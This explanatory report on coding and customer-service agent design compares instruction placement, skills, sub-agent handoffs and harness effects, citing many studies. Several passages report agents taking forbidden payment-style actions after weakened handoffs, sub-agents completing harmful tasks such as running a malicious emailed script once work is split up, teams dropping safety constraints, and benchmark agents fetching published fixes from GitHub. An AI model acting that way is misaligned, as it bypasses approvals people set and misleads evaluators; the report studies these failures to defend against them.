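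Location matters more when two rules conflict. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) distinguish six places, or surfaces, from which a coding agent receives instructions: the harness's built-in instructions (which users usually cannot edit), the system prompt, tool descriptions, skill descriptions, project files and the user's message. To move a rule between surfaces, they reword it to suit each one while keeping its meaning. A rule about short summaries reads "Keep generated summaries compact" in the system prompt and "Output style: compact summaries" in a project file. The wording therefore changes slightly with the location, as it usually would in a real refactor.

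Their conflict pilot tested nine model builds on four pairs of contradictory style rules. Each run placed the two rules of a pair on different surfaces. Other runs swapped the rules, so that a surface would not look stronger just because its rule was easier to follow. Code, not an LLM judge, determined which rule the agent had obeyed, and 889 of the 916 runs gave a clear result. The table shows each surface's average rank in these conflicts, next to how often agents followed rules in the main benchmark, which covered 12 models and 60 coding tasks.

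| Where the rule stood | Mean rank in a conflict (1 is best, 5 is worst) | Rules followed in the main benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.22 | 73.6% |
| Project file | 2.22 | 79.1% |
| User's message | 2.22 | 54.5% |
| Tool description | 3.78 | 83.1% |
| Skill description | 4.56 | 78.6% |

Huang and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each surface i a strength θᵢ and estimates the chance that its rule prevails over one on surface j:

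Pr(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

The system prompt's strength is 0.57, the tool description's is −0.53 and the skill description's is −1.29. Models therefore follow a rule in the system prompt over a contrary rule in a tool description about 75% of the time, and over one in a skill description about 87% of the time. The user's message comes last but only ties for the highest strength, so models do not simply follow whatever they read last.

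The full ordering appeared in 97% of resamplings of the data, but in only six of the nine builds when each was considered separately. The builds were already old when the paper appeared, and its four conflicts were about style, which is a narrow basis for predictions about refunds. The skill surface is a description of when to use a skill and which rules apply to its use, so the result may not carry over to a rule deep in the instructions that a skill loads later.

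The right-hand column is not a fair ranking of the surfaces, because each surface carried different rules, and the user's messages carried only rules that went against the models' habits. Still, agents followed rules in skill descriptions about as often as rules elsewhere, which fits the finding of Han and colleagues. Agents seem to follow a rule nearly as often after it moves into a skill, unless something left in the prompt conflicts with it.

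### Rules the model would have followed anyway

An agent may follow a rule only because it would have acted that way anyway. To identify such cases, Huang and colleagues reran tasks without the rule on nine model builds. If at least five builds agreed, the team labelled the rule as either matching the models' default behaviour or opposing it ("against-prior"). Many other labels came from earlier human curation, which supplied slightly more of the against-prior labels than the reruns did.

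All 12 models were less accurate on against-prior rules than on the full set of rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, fell from 85.9% to 78.6%. The gap averaged 5.8 points overall and 13.1 points among the verdicts that code alone could check. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because an LLM judge took part in 87% of the verdicts, and when a different model judged a sample of them again, the two agreed on only 62%.

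A release gate needs the same control, because default behaviour can hide a loading failure. Suppose the skill loads in a share L of the relevant cases. Let q be the compliance rate when it loads, and d the rate when the model has no rule at all. Then, if the skill's absence has no other effect:

compliance after the move = L·q + (1 − L)·d

If the agent follows the rule as reliably when the skill loads as it did when the rule was in the prompt, compliance before the move was q, and the move lowers it by (1 − L)(q − d). Say the shop's approval rule loads half the time (L = 0.5) and the agent obeys it 97% of the time when it loads (q = 0.97). The team might test with suspicious requests, such as a third refund in a week, where the model would ask a supervisor 90% of the time even without the rule (d = 0.9). Compliance then drops from 97% to 93.5%, which is within a five-point margin. With an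 ordinary customer and a broken coffee machine, the model might ask only 10% of the time without the rule (d = 0.1), and compliance would drop to 53.5% at the same load rate.

The team should therefore test three versions: the rule in the prompt, the rule in the skill, and no rule. If the agent handles a case as well with no rule as with the rule in the prompt, that case is almost no use for judging the move. Default behavior differs between models, so the team has to run the no-rule version on its own model and repeat it after an upgrade.

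### The case for moving text out

Vercel's team initially favored skills because they expected a clean separation of concerns and little context overhead, with the agent loading only what it needed. After the test, they still recommend skills for tasks that a user starts explicitly, such as upgrading a project to a new version. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) argue that the timing of an instruction also matters. An agent doesn't need advice on scanning a storage bucket while it plans, but the advice is critical when it scans. Giving the advice too early wastes context, and text in the middle of a long context tends to lose influence.

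Another argument for moving instructions out of the system prompt is that a long prompt collects contradictory rules written for different situations. The shop might tell its agent always to ask for a photo of damaged electronics and never to ask for one of spoiled food. If both rules are in the prompt, the model has to work out which applies each time, whereas it usually reads only one if they are in separate skills.

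*Lost in Implicit Routing* gives the best evidence that irrelevant instructions do harm. On ten tasks with 1,000 unrelated skills installed, agents loaded 18.6% of the skills they needed. Replacing the names, descriptions and locations of the unrelated skills with placeholders of about the same length raised this to 63.9%, not far below the 73.5% reached with no extra skills. Since the length hardly changed, most of the harm came from what the descriptions meant. However, the experiment measured how often agents loaded skills, not how well they obeyed rules.

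The same result limits the argument for moving instructions into skills, because every skill leaves a description in the context. A team that splits one long prompt into sixty skills replaces some competing text with other competing text. Adding skills also reduces the saving in length. In the main experiment, adding 1,000 skills quadrupled the tokens an agent read in a run, from 485,000 to 1.95 million. *SkillsBench* found that sets of at most three modules did better than larger bundles, which gives some support for keeping skills few and narrow. But it compares skills with no skills, so it cannot show whether the same text would have worked better in the prompt.

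Vahdat and Vaezipoor come closest to testing the argument about timing. Their system turns users' corrections into short rules and inserts each one when the agent reaches the step it applies to. In 71 scenarios it reached 95% compliance, compared with 55% for a simple search over past conversations, and added about a tenth as much text. Timing alone does not explain the improvement, because the system also rewrote the corrections as commands and resolved conflicts between them. Unlike with a skill, the harness decides when a rule appears, so the model cannot fail to load it.

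None of these studies compares a long prompt full of contradictory rules with the same rules spread over several skills. The claim about contradictions is plausible but rests mostly on reasoning, and moving only one of two conflicting rules could make matters worse. For example, the shop's prompt might also say to settle complaints in the first reply whenever possible. While this rule and the approval rule are both in the prompt, neither has an advantage from its position. Once the approval rule moves into a skill, the conflict pilot suggests that the instruction to settle quickly will usually prevail. A team should resolve such conflicts before moving any instructions.

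### The refund rule inside a skill

Suppose the shop moves its approval rule into the skill on refunds and returns, and the refund tool has no check of its own. A customer who writes "I want a refund for order 1182" will probably still get the correct treatment. The rule can now fail in these cases:

- The customer doesn't mention a refund. "My coffee machine arrived broken, what now?" looks like a complaint, so the model decides on a refund itself and pays without opening the skill.
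- The task looks easy. The model already has the refund tool and sees no need for guidance.
- The customer asks about a late parcel, a wrong address, a missing invoice and a refund in one message, and each has its own skill. If each skill loads 60% of the time, independently of the others, all four load in only 13% of such conversations.
- The skill loads too late. The model has already promised 260 euros and reads the rule only when it is about to pay.
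- The skill loads, but the prompt's instruction to settle complaints quickly prevails.
- The conversation runs long, and compaction removes the skill's text before the payment.
- The skill loads when it shouldn't. A customer wants to exchange a 230-euro kettle, and the agent asks a supervisor to approve a refund that nobody requested. Han and colleagues found that the models best at using skills tended to be worse at leaving them alone when only the topic matched.

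The simplest protection is to keep the sentence about 200 euros in the prompt, where it takes up a few dozen tokens, and move the procedure for contacting a supervisor into the skill. The harness can also insert the skill's text whenever the model requests a refund, before the payment goes through. An instruction in the prompt to open the skill before any refund would also help, but Vercel found that the effect of such an instruction depends heavily on its wording.

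If the rule does move, the shop can test loading separately from compliance. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), a published plan for a study of skill loading, requires each skill to load in all 60 runs of a task that clearly calls for it before it enters the study. A skill that loads 95% of the time would pass this test only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The shop could run the same test on each kind of conversation where loading is in doubt, starting with the customer who never says "refund". Passing would be good evidence of a loading rate above 95%, which may be enough for a rule about tone but not for a limit on payments.

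## What is lost or gained when work moves to a sub-agent, or back?

A loaded skill's text sits in the same context as everything else the model has read. When work moves to a sub-agent, it leaves that context, and the orchestrator and sub-agent can exchange information only through two messages, the handoff and the sub-agent's final answer. If the shop's refund sub-agent returns "the refund could not be completed", the orchestrator can't determine whether the payment system was down or the approval rule applied, and the customer needs a different reply in each case.

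This separation is also why developers use sub-agents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends them for jobs that require reading dozens of files, because the files stay out of the main context, and for independent jobs that can run at the same time. It recommends a single session for small tasks, edits to the same file, and work where each step needs the full output of the previous one.

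*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recent models on 166 office tasks, running each as a single agent and with specialised sub-agents it could call on. Most of the open-weight models solved more tasks with sub-agents, usually at a higher cost. Qwen3.8-Max gained 10.2 points for about one extra dollar per task, while Kimi K3 gained as much and spent 40 cents less. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, solved fewer tasks with sub-agents and cost more. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated work in 93.5% of the tasks that the researchers had judged a single agent could handle efficiently.

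Delegation does not explain all of these differences. In 559 of the 1,328 comparisons, the main agent had sub-agents available but used none, so any change must come from the different instructions or from chance. Sub-agents helped mostly by keeping bulky material out of the main context or by working in parallel. In more than half of the cases where a success turned into a failure, the cause was a sub-agent's failure that carried through to the final result. When given an ideal delegation plan for each task, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded about as often as it did alone, in roughly 13% fewer steps but at more than three times the cost.

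### How a requirement becomes advice

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, examined what handoffs do to one kind of information, a blocker. A blocker is an unresolved condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. They describe it with four fields, shown here for the 260-euro coffee machine:

- **Stop status:** do not pay yet.
- **Prerequisite:** a supervisor's approval is missing.
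- **Authority:** the supervisor on duty can give it.
- **Fallback:** until then, request approval and tell the customer that the refund is waiting for it.

In each episode of the experiment, a reviewer read the full policy and identified the blocker, a second model call wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action from a fixed list. The executor could see the task and the handoff but not the full policy. The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations, on tasks such as exporting customer data or sharing a restricted document. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every one, so any loss happened afterwards.

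The researchers had the handoff pass the blocker on in full in the control episodes and apply one of five transformations to it in the others. They counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff left out essential parts of it or no longer presented it as something to settle before acting. For transformations with several versions, the table shows the most damaging one. The example wordings are invented for the shop.

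| Transformation | How it might read at the shop | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | "Do not pay until the supervisor approves." | 0% | 0% |
| Compression over several handoffs | "Broken coffee machine, 260 euros, approval noted." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral | "Check whether this still needs approval." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence (repeated reassurance) | "Everyone who looked at this considers it low-risk." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
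| Plan assimilation | "Refund today as planned and sort out approval on the way." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | "A similar order went through last week." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Most of these wordings still mention the approval but no longer connect the missing approval to the payment. Ownership deferral, which turns a named person's duty into an optional check by the next agent, damaged fewer handoffs than compression but led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. Compression did far less harm when the summary kept a fixed structure. It then deactivated 27.8% of blockers, and the executor never chose a forbidden action.

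These percentages do not estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail. The researchers introduced each transformation deliberately, in synthetic tasks with a short list of possible actions. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let a caveat alone stop it, so once a blocker had become a caveat, the instructions allowed the executor to proceed. Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its thinking mode did so in 58.3% of episodes. The experiment does show that a change in wording alone can weaken one agent's correct finding before it reaches the next agent.

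### Repairing the handoff or stopping the action

To test a repair, Sun and colleagues ran each of 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, through the executor by two routes, which gave 128 runs per version. Without repair, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, it recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs and never chose a forbidden action. Besides adding a sentence, the repair updated the handoff's status fields and replaced its recommended action.

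The stop status mattered most. When the repair left it out, the executor still chose a forbidden action in 7.0% of runs, but leaving out any one of the other three fields made no difference to its actions. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4%. For the shop, "do not pay until a supervisor approves" is therefore a much stronger handoff than "supervisor approval is missing."

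The researchers then kept the same 64 handoffs but told the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs still had a deactivated blocker. A test that checked only the final action would have passed nearly every run.

The damage still matters because other agents may rely on the same text. Suppose the shop's refund tool blocks the 260 euro refund, so the final action is correct. The handoff still goes into the case notes, with the faulty claim that the refund only needs a quick check. The next day another agent reads the notes and issues 260 euros in store credit through a tool that lacks the refund tool's safeguard.

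Damage can also appear before any action goes wrong. In a separate comparison of summaries, a light summary deactivated a quarter of the blockers without causing any forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff, which passed through one more stage, deactivated all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of episodes. The versions differed in length, framing and structure, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the harm. A team could still catch this kind of loss earlier by comparing handoffs with the original findings than by waiting for a wrong payment.

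### What does not come back

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on simple factual questions that need a web search, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. Either a single agent did all the searching, or an orchestrator without search tools had to pass each item to a sub-agent running on the same model. On facts from before the models' training data ended, both setups answered 77% of items correctly. On later facts, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrator 66%. Allowing the orchestrator to answer from memory when it saw fit lowered its score slightly, to 64%.

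Some of the loss happened when the orchestrator passed the question to the sub-agent. Orchestrators added details to the question, and for recent books these were mostly wrong. GPT-5, asked about a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*, told its sub-agent to find the release date of a song with that title. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was correct for the song. In another case the orchestrator described a new novel as a film. The right book appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results, but the sub-agent still answered 1913, and the orchestrator accepted this. A single agent can make the same false assumption, but it sees the search results that contradict that assumption.

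Information was also lost on the way back from sub-agents to the orchestrator. When a website refused access, single agents answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% when delegation was compulsory and 52% when it was optional. The orchestrator sees the error only if the sub-agent reports it, and may otherwise send another sub-agent to the same blocked page. Part of the gap may instead arise because the affected items differed between set-ups, and because a single agent could spread its search allowance across all the items in a question, while each sub-agent had only two searches and three page visits.

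Asking sub-agents to report pages they could not open helped one model and hurt another. On the 2025 growth figures, the instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35% to 44% when it had to delegate, still far below the 89% it reached alone. It lowered the accuracy of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from 73% to 64%. Passing the sub-agent's full trace to the orchestrator would restore the missing information, but it would also bring back the long context that delegation was meant to avoid.

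Orchestrators sometimes reject correct results from sub-agents or request them again. In one run, a sub-agent correctly reported that a novel came out in 2016, but the orchestrator had the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Such rejections were rare, at 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers. More often, the orchestrator sent out the same task again after receiving the right answer, which happened with 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about newer ones. For a question about books, the repetition only wastes time and money. But a refund sub-agent that receives the same task twice might issue two refunds, unless the tool checks for earlier ones.

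### Harmless pieces of a harmful task

Dividing a task among agents can also hide the harm in it. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer on 300 tasks with innocent instructions that could lead to harm. For example, an agent might be told to follow the instructions in an email, which ask it to run an attached script that is malicious. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks. When it operated the screen as a sub-agent under a GPT-5 orchestrator, the figure was 92.7%.

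To isolate the effect of dividing the work, the researchers chose 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had consistently refused when working alone but consistently failed to refuse as a sub-agent. They then ran the model alone again. It caused harm in 27.9% of the tasks when given the user's original request, and in 79.1% when given the orchestrator's full list of subtasks instead. Giving the model all the subtasks together was therefore not enough for it to detect the danger. The researchers chose these tasks because they showed a large contrast, so the effect on a typical task is probably smaller.

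The orchestrator still sees the original request, but the size of the subtasks it hands over also seems to affect whether it refuses. On 80 tasks, the researchers varied how many actions the sub-agent could take before reporting back. With a limit of two or five actions, the orchestrator refused 5 of the 80 tasks. With ten it refused 7, and with twenty, which let it hand over the entire job at once, it refused 15. The researchers attribute this to large subtasks forcing the orchestrator to spell out the whole plan, for example "log in to the bank and transfer the money", whereas "type the username" looks harmless. The counts are small and come from one pair of models, and even with a limit of twenty, the orchestrator did not refuse 65 of the tasks.

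The shop could have the same problem. If the orchestrator splits a refund into "look up the price", "find the customer's card" and "send 260 euros to this card", the last instruction doesn't look like a refund that needs approval. Both agents are more likely to notice that the approval rule applies if the orchestrator hands over the whole refund as one task, with its reason and conditions.

### Responsibility for the whole

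Even when the information is available, an agent may leave a problem for another agent to handle. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on twelve tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. Teams tended to drop constraints that the managing agent did not write into a subtask. When building a news recommender, for instance, single agents mostly combined a model's predictions with fixed filters against misinformation, while teams almost always left the filters out. Reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

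Several of the same researchers later investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the result showed which goal the agents gave up. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders.

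With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news recommender, by contrast, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the gaps for the other four models ranged from 12 to 17.

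The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could act. They recorded whether any agent in a run tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Then they estimated how much of each set-up's advantage over the plain team these three behaviours explained:

| Set-up | Advantage over the plain team, in points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
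|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not clearly above zero) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

Most of the single agent's estimated advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tried to fix the problem. This fits the idea that agents in a team keep to their own subtasks. Developers often want this, because an agent that changes things outside its assignment can also do damage.

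The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the 84% figure makes it seem. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote the transcript for each one. This kind of statistical adjustment also can't prove causation. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

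Whether or not that explanation is right, the best remedy combined two changes. The manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one coder became safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. With both changes, teams returned to about the level of a single agent on both tasks, except that Opus 4.6 stayed 8 points behind on the recommender. Either change alone was less reliable. Peer review, manager review and even safety-focused reviews did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either.

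The size of the gap is hard to predict for a new model. Shen and colleagues found that moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on the sepsis task, but Srinivasan and colleagues, using a somewhat different team, found large gaps on that task for three later models. Shen and colleagues also found little or no consistent gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, while the follow-up by Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. A shop that splits its agent should therefore repeat the comparison on its own model. It should also make one agent responsible for whether the whole refund is allowed, and give that agent the full case and the power to stop the payment.

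### Merging agents back into one

Bringing the work back into one agent removes the handoff and everything that can go wrong in it. Li's three conditions for a faithful conversion (exchanges that can run in sequence, a shared history and a single model) sort the common designs as follows:

| Design | Convertible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, in which each agent passes its work to the next | Yes | The steps already run in order |
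| Router that assigns work to others and combines the results | Yes | The workers can take turns |
| Writer and critic who revise in a loop | Yes | Both can work from the same history |
| Debate between opponents | No | The agents have opposed aims |
| Independent attempts, of which the best one counts | No | Later attempts would see the earlier ones |
| Agents with private information | No | A single context holds everything |

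A group whose members run on different models can't be converted either, so a refund sub-agent on a cheaper model would not qualify.

Li converted one example of each of the first three designs and compared accuracy and average token use:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, several agents | Accuracy, one agent | Tokens, several agents | Tokens, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
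| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

Accuracy changed by −2 to +4 points, while the single agent used 53.7% fewer tokens and took about half as long on average. The savings came mainly from no longer repeating the task and earlier results to each agent.

The evidence for the savings is stronger than the evidence for equal accuracy. The model was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and the tasks were easy. For HumanEval, Li checked only whether the programs had valid syntax, so the two scores of 100% are almost no evidence that the programs worked. All the scores are multiples of two points, which is consistent with 50 questions per benchmark. If so, the four-point gain is a difference of two questions. The converted agent did all its work in one response, with labelled sections for steps such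 as solving and verifying. It used no tools and did not have to load any skills, so the experiment was very different from merging two agents that each take dozens of steps.

If the shop merges its refund sub-agent into the main agent, the main agent can see an approval given earlier in the conversation when it pays the refund. But the sub-agent always had the approval rule in its context. If its instructions become one more skill in a long list, the main agent may pay before the rule is loaded.

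### When isolation is the point

Some sub-agents are useful because they lack the main agent's context. Anthropic recommends a separate agent for reviewing finished work, since it does not inherit the assumptions of the session that produced it. A reviewer merged into the main agent would read the whole conversation, including the main agent's reasons for thinking the refund was fine. Li's table lists a writer and critic as convertible, but only if both work from the same history. A critic deliberately given less of that history is one of the designs that can't be converted.

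Independent attempts need to be kept separate for the same reason. If three sub-agents assess a disputed refund and agree, their agreement is stronger evidence when none has read the others' answers.

Permissions are another reason to keep agents apart. In Claude Code, a research sub-agent can have read-only access while another can edit files. The shop might have customers' attachments read by a sub-agent that has no payment tools. Merging that sub-agent into the main agent would let an instruction hidden in an attachment reach the agent that can make payments.

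To check the 260-euro refund, an isolated reviewer still needs the approval rule, the order record and the proposed payment, preferably from the shop's systems rather than the main agent's summary, where the requirement may already have become advice. It also needs the authority to stop the payment, because the reviewing agents in the team experiments often approved work without looking beyond the part they were given. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent it is checking may make the same mistake, because a fresh context does not remove weaknesses that come from training.

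## Are these effects larger than the variation between identical runs?

An agent's score can change between identical runs because a small random difference early in a run can lead to different actions later. If the shop's agent handles 91% of test conversations correctly before an architecture change and 88% after it, the change may have done harm, or the difference may be due to chance. A team can measure how much scores vary by chance by rerunning the same model in the same harness on the same tasks.

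Few comparisons of harnesses include reruns, which is one reason researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Some report that changing the harness affects scores more than changing the model. Others find that much of the difference comes from noise, extra spending or a poor fit between the harness and the benchmark.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from real projects. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, which control how randomly the model picks each word, and ran each combination ten times. The scores of the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Runs differed even at a temperature of zero,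 which in theory makes the output repeatable, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still affect the model's choices. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

Results on individual tasks vary much more between identical runs than the average score does. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on a typical attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran one configuration five times. The overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.94, but of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results.

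A flip is a test case whose result differs between two runs. If an agent passes a case with probability p, two identical runs give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5. If a change moves the probability to p′, the old and new versions differ with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). For p = 0.5 this is 50% for any p′. An improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore produces no more flips than a rerun, but 40% of runs go from fail to pass and only 10% from pass to fail, so a team has to compare the direction of flips as well as their number.

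### Evidence that the harness matters more than the model

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The scores of six leading models in the standardised harness spanned only 4.9 points, about half the 9.5-point gap between the two harnesses.

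Zhang and colleagues also give an example with a larger gap, citing Holistic Agent Leaderboard results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the SWE-Agent harness and 34% in HAL Generalist, while GPT-5 Medium scored 46% and 12%. GPT-5 Medium is behind when both models use the same harness, but its score in SWE-Agent is higher than Sonnet's in HAL Generalist.

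The study of randomness by Bjarnason and colleagues also shows a clear harness effect. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in the other, with ten runs in each. That gap is too large for the run-to-run variation they measured to explain. For DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature, the same two harnesses differed by only 3 points, in the opposite direction.

OpenAI gives one reason for such gaps in its advice on third-party evaluations. GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattack exercises when the harness used compaction to preserve relevant context during long interactions. A standardised harness without such a feature can understate what the model can do.

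Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination. The minimal harness had no retries, context compression or checking. The improved one added compression and retries, and the full one added checks and the ability to return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
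|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. But the researchers chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and built very different harnesses, which favoured this result. They restrict their thesis to models of similar ability and don't claim that the ratio holds everywhere. They also count six reversals in the models' ranking out of a possible nine, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

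### Evidence for noise, cost and poor fit

In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026), Liu and Han compared the effects of swapping the harness and swapping the model with the variation between identical runs. They ran seven models in three harnesses that developers use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. To measure the variation between runs, they repeated the tasks for every model in at least one harness, and for five models in all three.

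On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of results. Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, while swapping the model flipped 26%. No harness was consistently ahead, and the researchers found no tasks that one harness could reliably solve and another could not. For two models, they examined the tasks on which a pair of harnesses disagreed in both of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times on five of these tasks, and the successful harness changed on seven. In a similar comparison between two models, the same model succeeded both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

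Equal flip rates alone don't prove that the harness has no effect, and 45 tasks are too few to detect most differences. The stronger evidence comes from running four models on a separate set of 445 tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

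A single run can mislead researchers into reporting a harness effect. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Liu and Han found two exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. The likely cause is a limit on response length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when it hits its limit, but OpenCode does not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks in two runs. This lead is less reliable because it is the largest of 21 comparisons and shrank to under 2 points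 on the larger set.

Costs differed more between harnesses than scores did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, an attempt in the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as in the cheapest, without a detectable gain in solved tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost difference was under 10%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar pattern, with the harness changing the pass rate by at most 8 points but token costs by a factor of 40.

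Sometimes a higher score does come from higher spending. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on speeding up programs and similar optimisation problems. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 out of 1 in one harness and 0.64 in another. But the second harness had a custom prompt that told the model to keep optimising and not to submit its first working solution, and it cost $2.05 per attempt instead of $0.40. GPT-5.4, which did well without such a prompt, gained little or nothing from it.

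A harness may also score badly because of a poor connection to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the software that connects it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one. They also had to discard their own early runs because the agents had web access and, in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, fetched the published fix from GitHub. In a test like that, a harness with a good search tool could score well without helping the model solve anything.

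### Why the estimates differ so much

How much the harness appears to matter depends partly on which models, harnesses and tasks the researchers include. The medical study by Wang and colleagues makes this dependence easier to see. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 tasks, and split each run's average score into five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun deviation

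The interaction measures whether a harness suits a particular model better or worse than the two averages would predict. Each part's share of the variation comes from squaring it and adding up the results over all runs. The model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12%, and differences between identical runs for the remaining 18%.

Applying the same method to the grid of Zhang and colleagues attributes about 88% of the variation to the harness, 3% to the model, and the rest to their interaction. Both sets of shares are correct for their own experiments, but a team can't assume they apply to its own agent. Shares varied even within the medical study. The harness and interaction together accounted for 40% of the variation on questions about long patient histories, while reruns alone accounted for 40% on workflows with clinical data, where agents rarely succeeded.

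Wang and colleagues also found that harnesses mostly affected whether the agent answered at all. On the two kinds of task where they could check this, answer rates for the same model differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports the smallest estimate. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals. Each model answered directly and through three harnesses, which produced 60,112 scored responses. The harness explained 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

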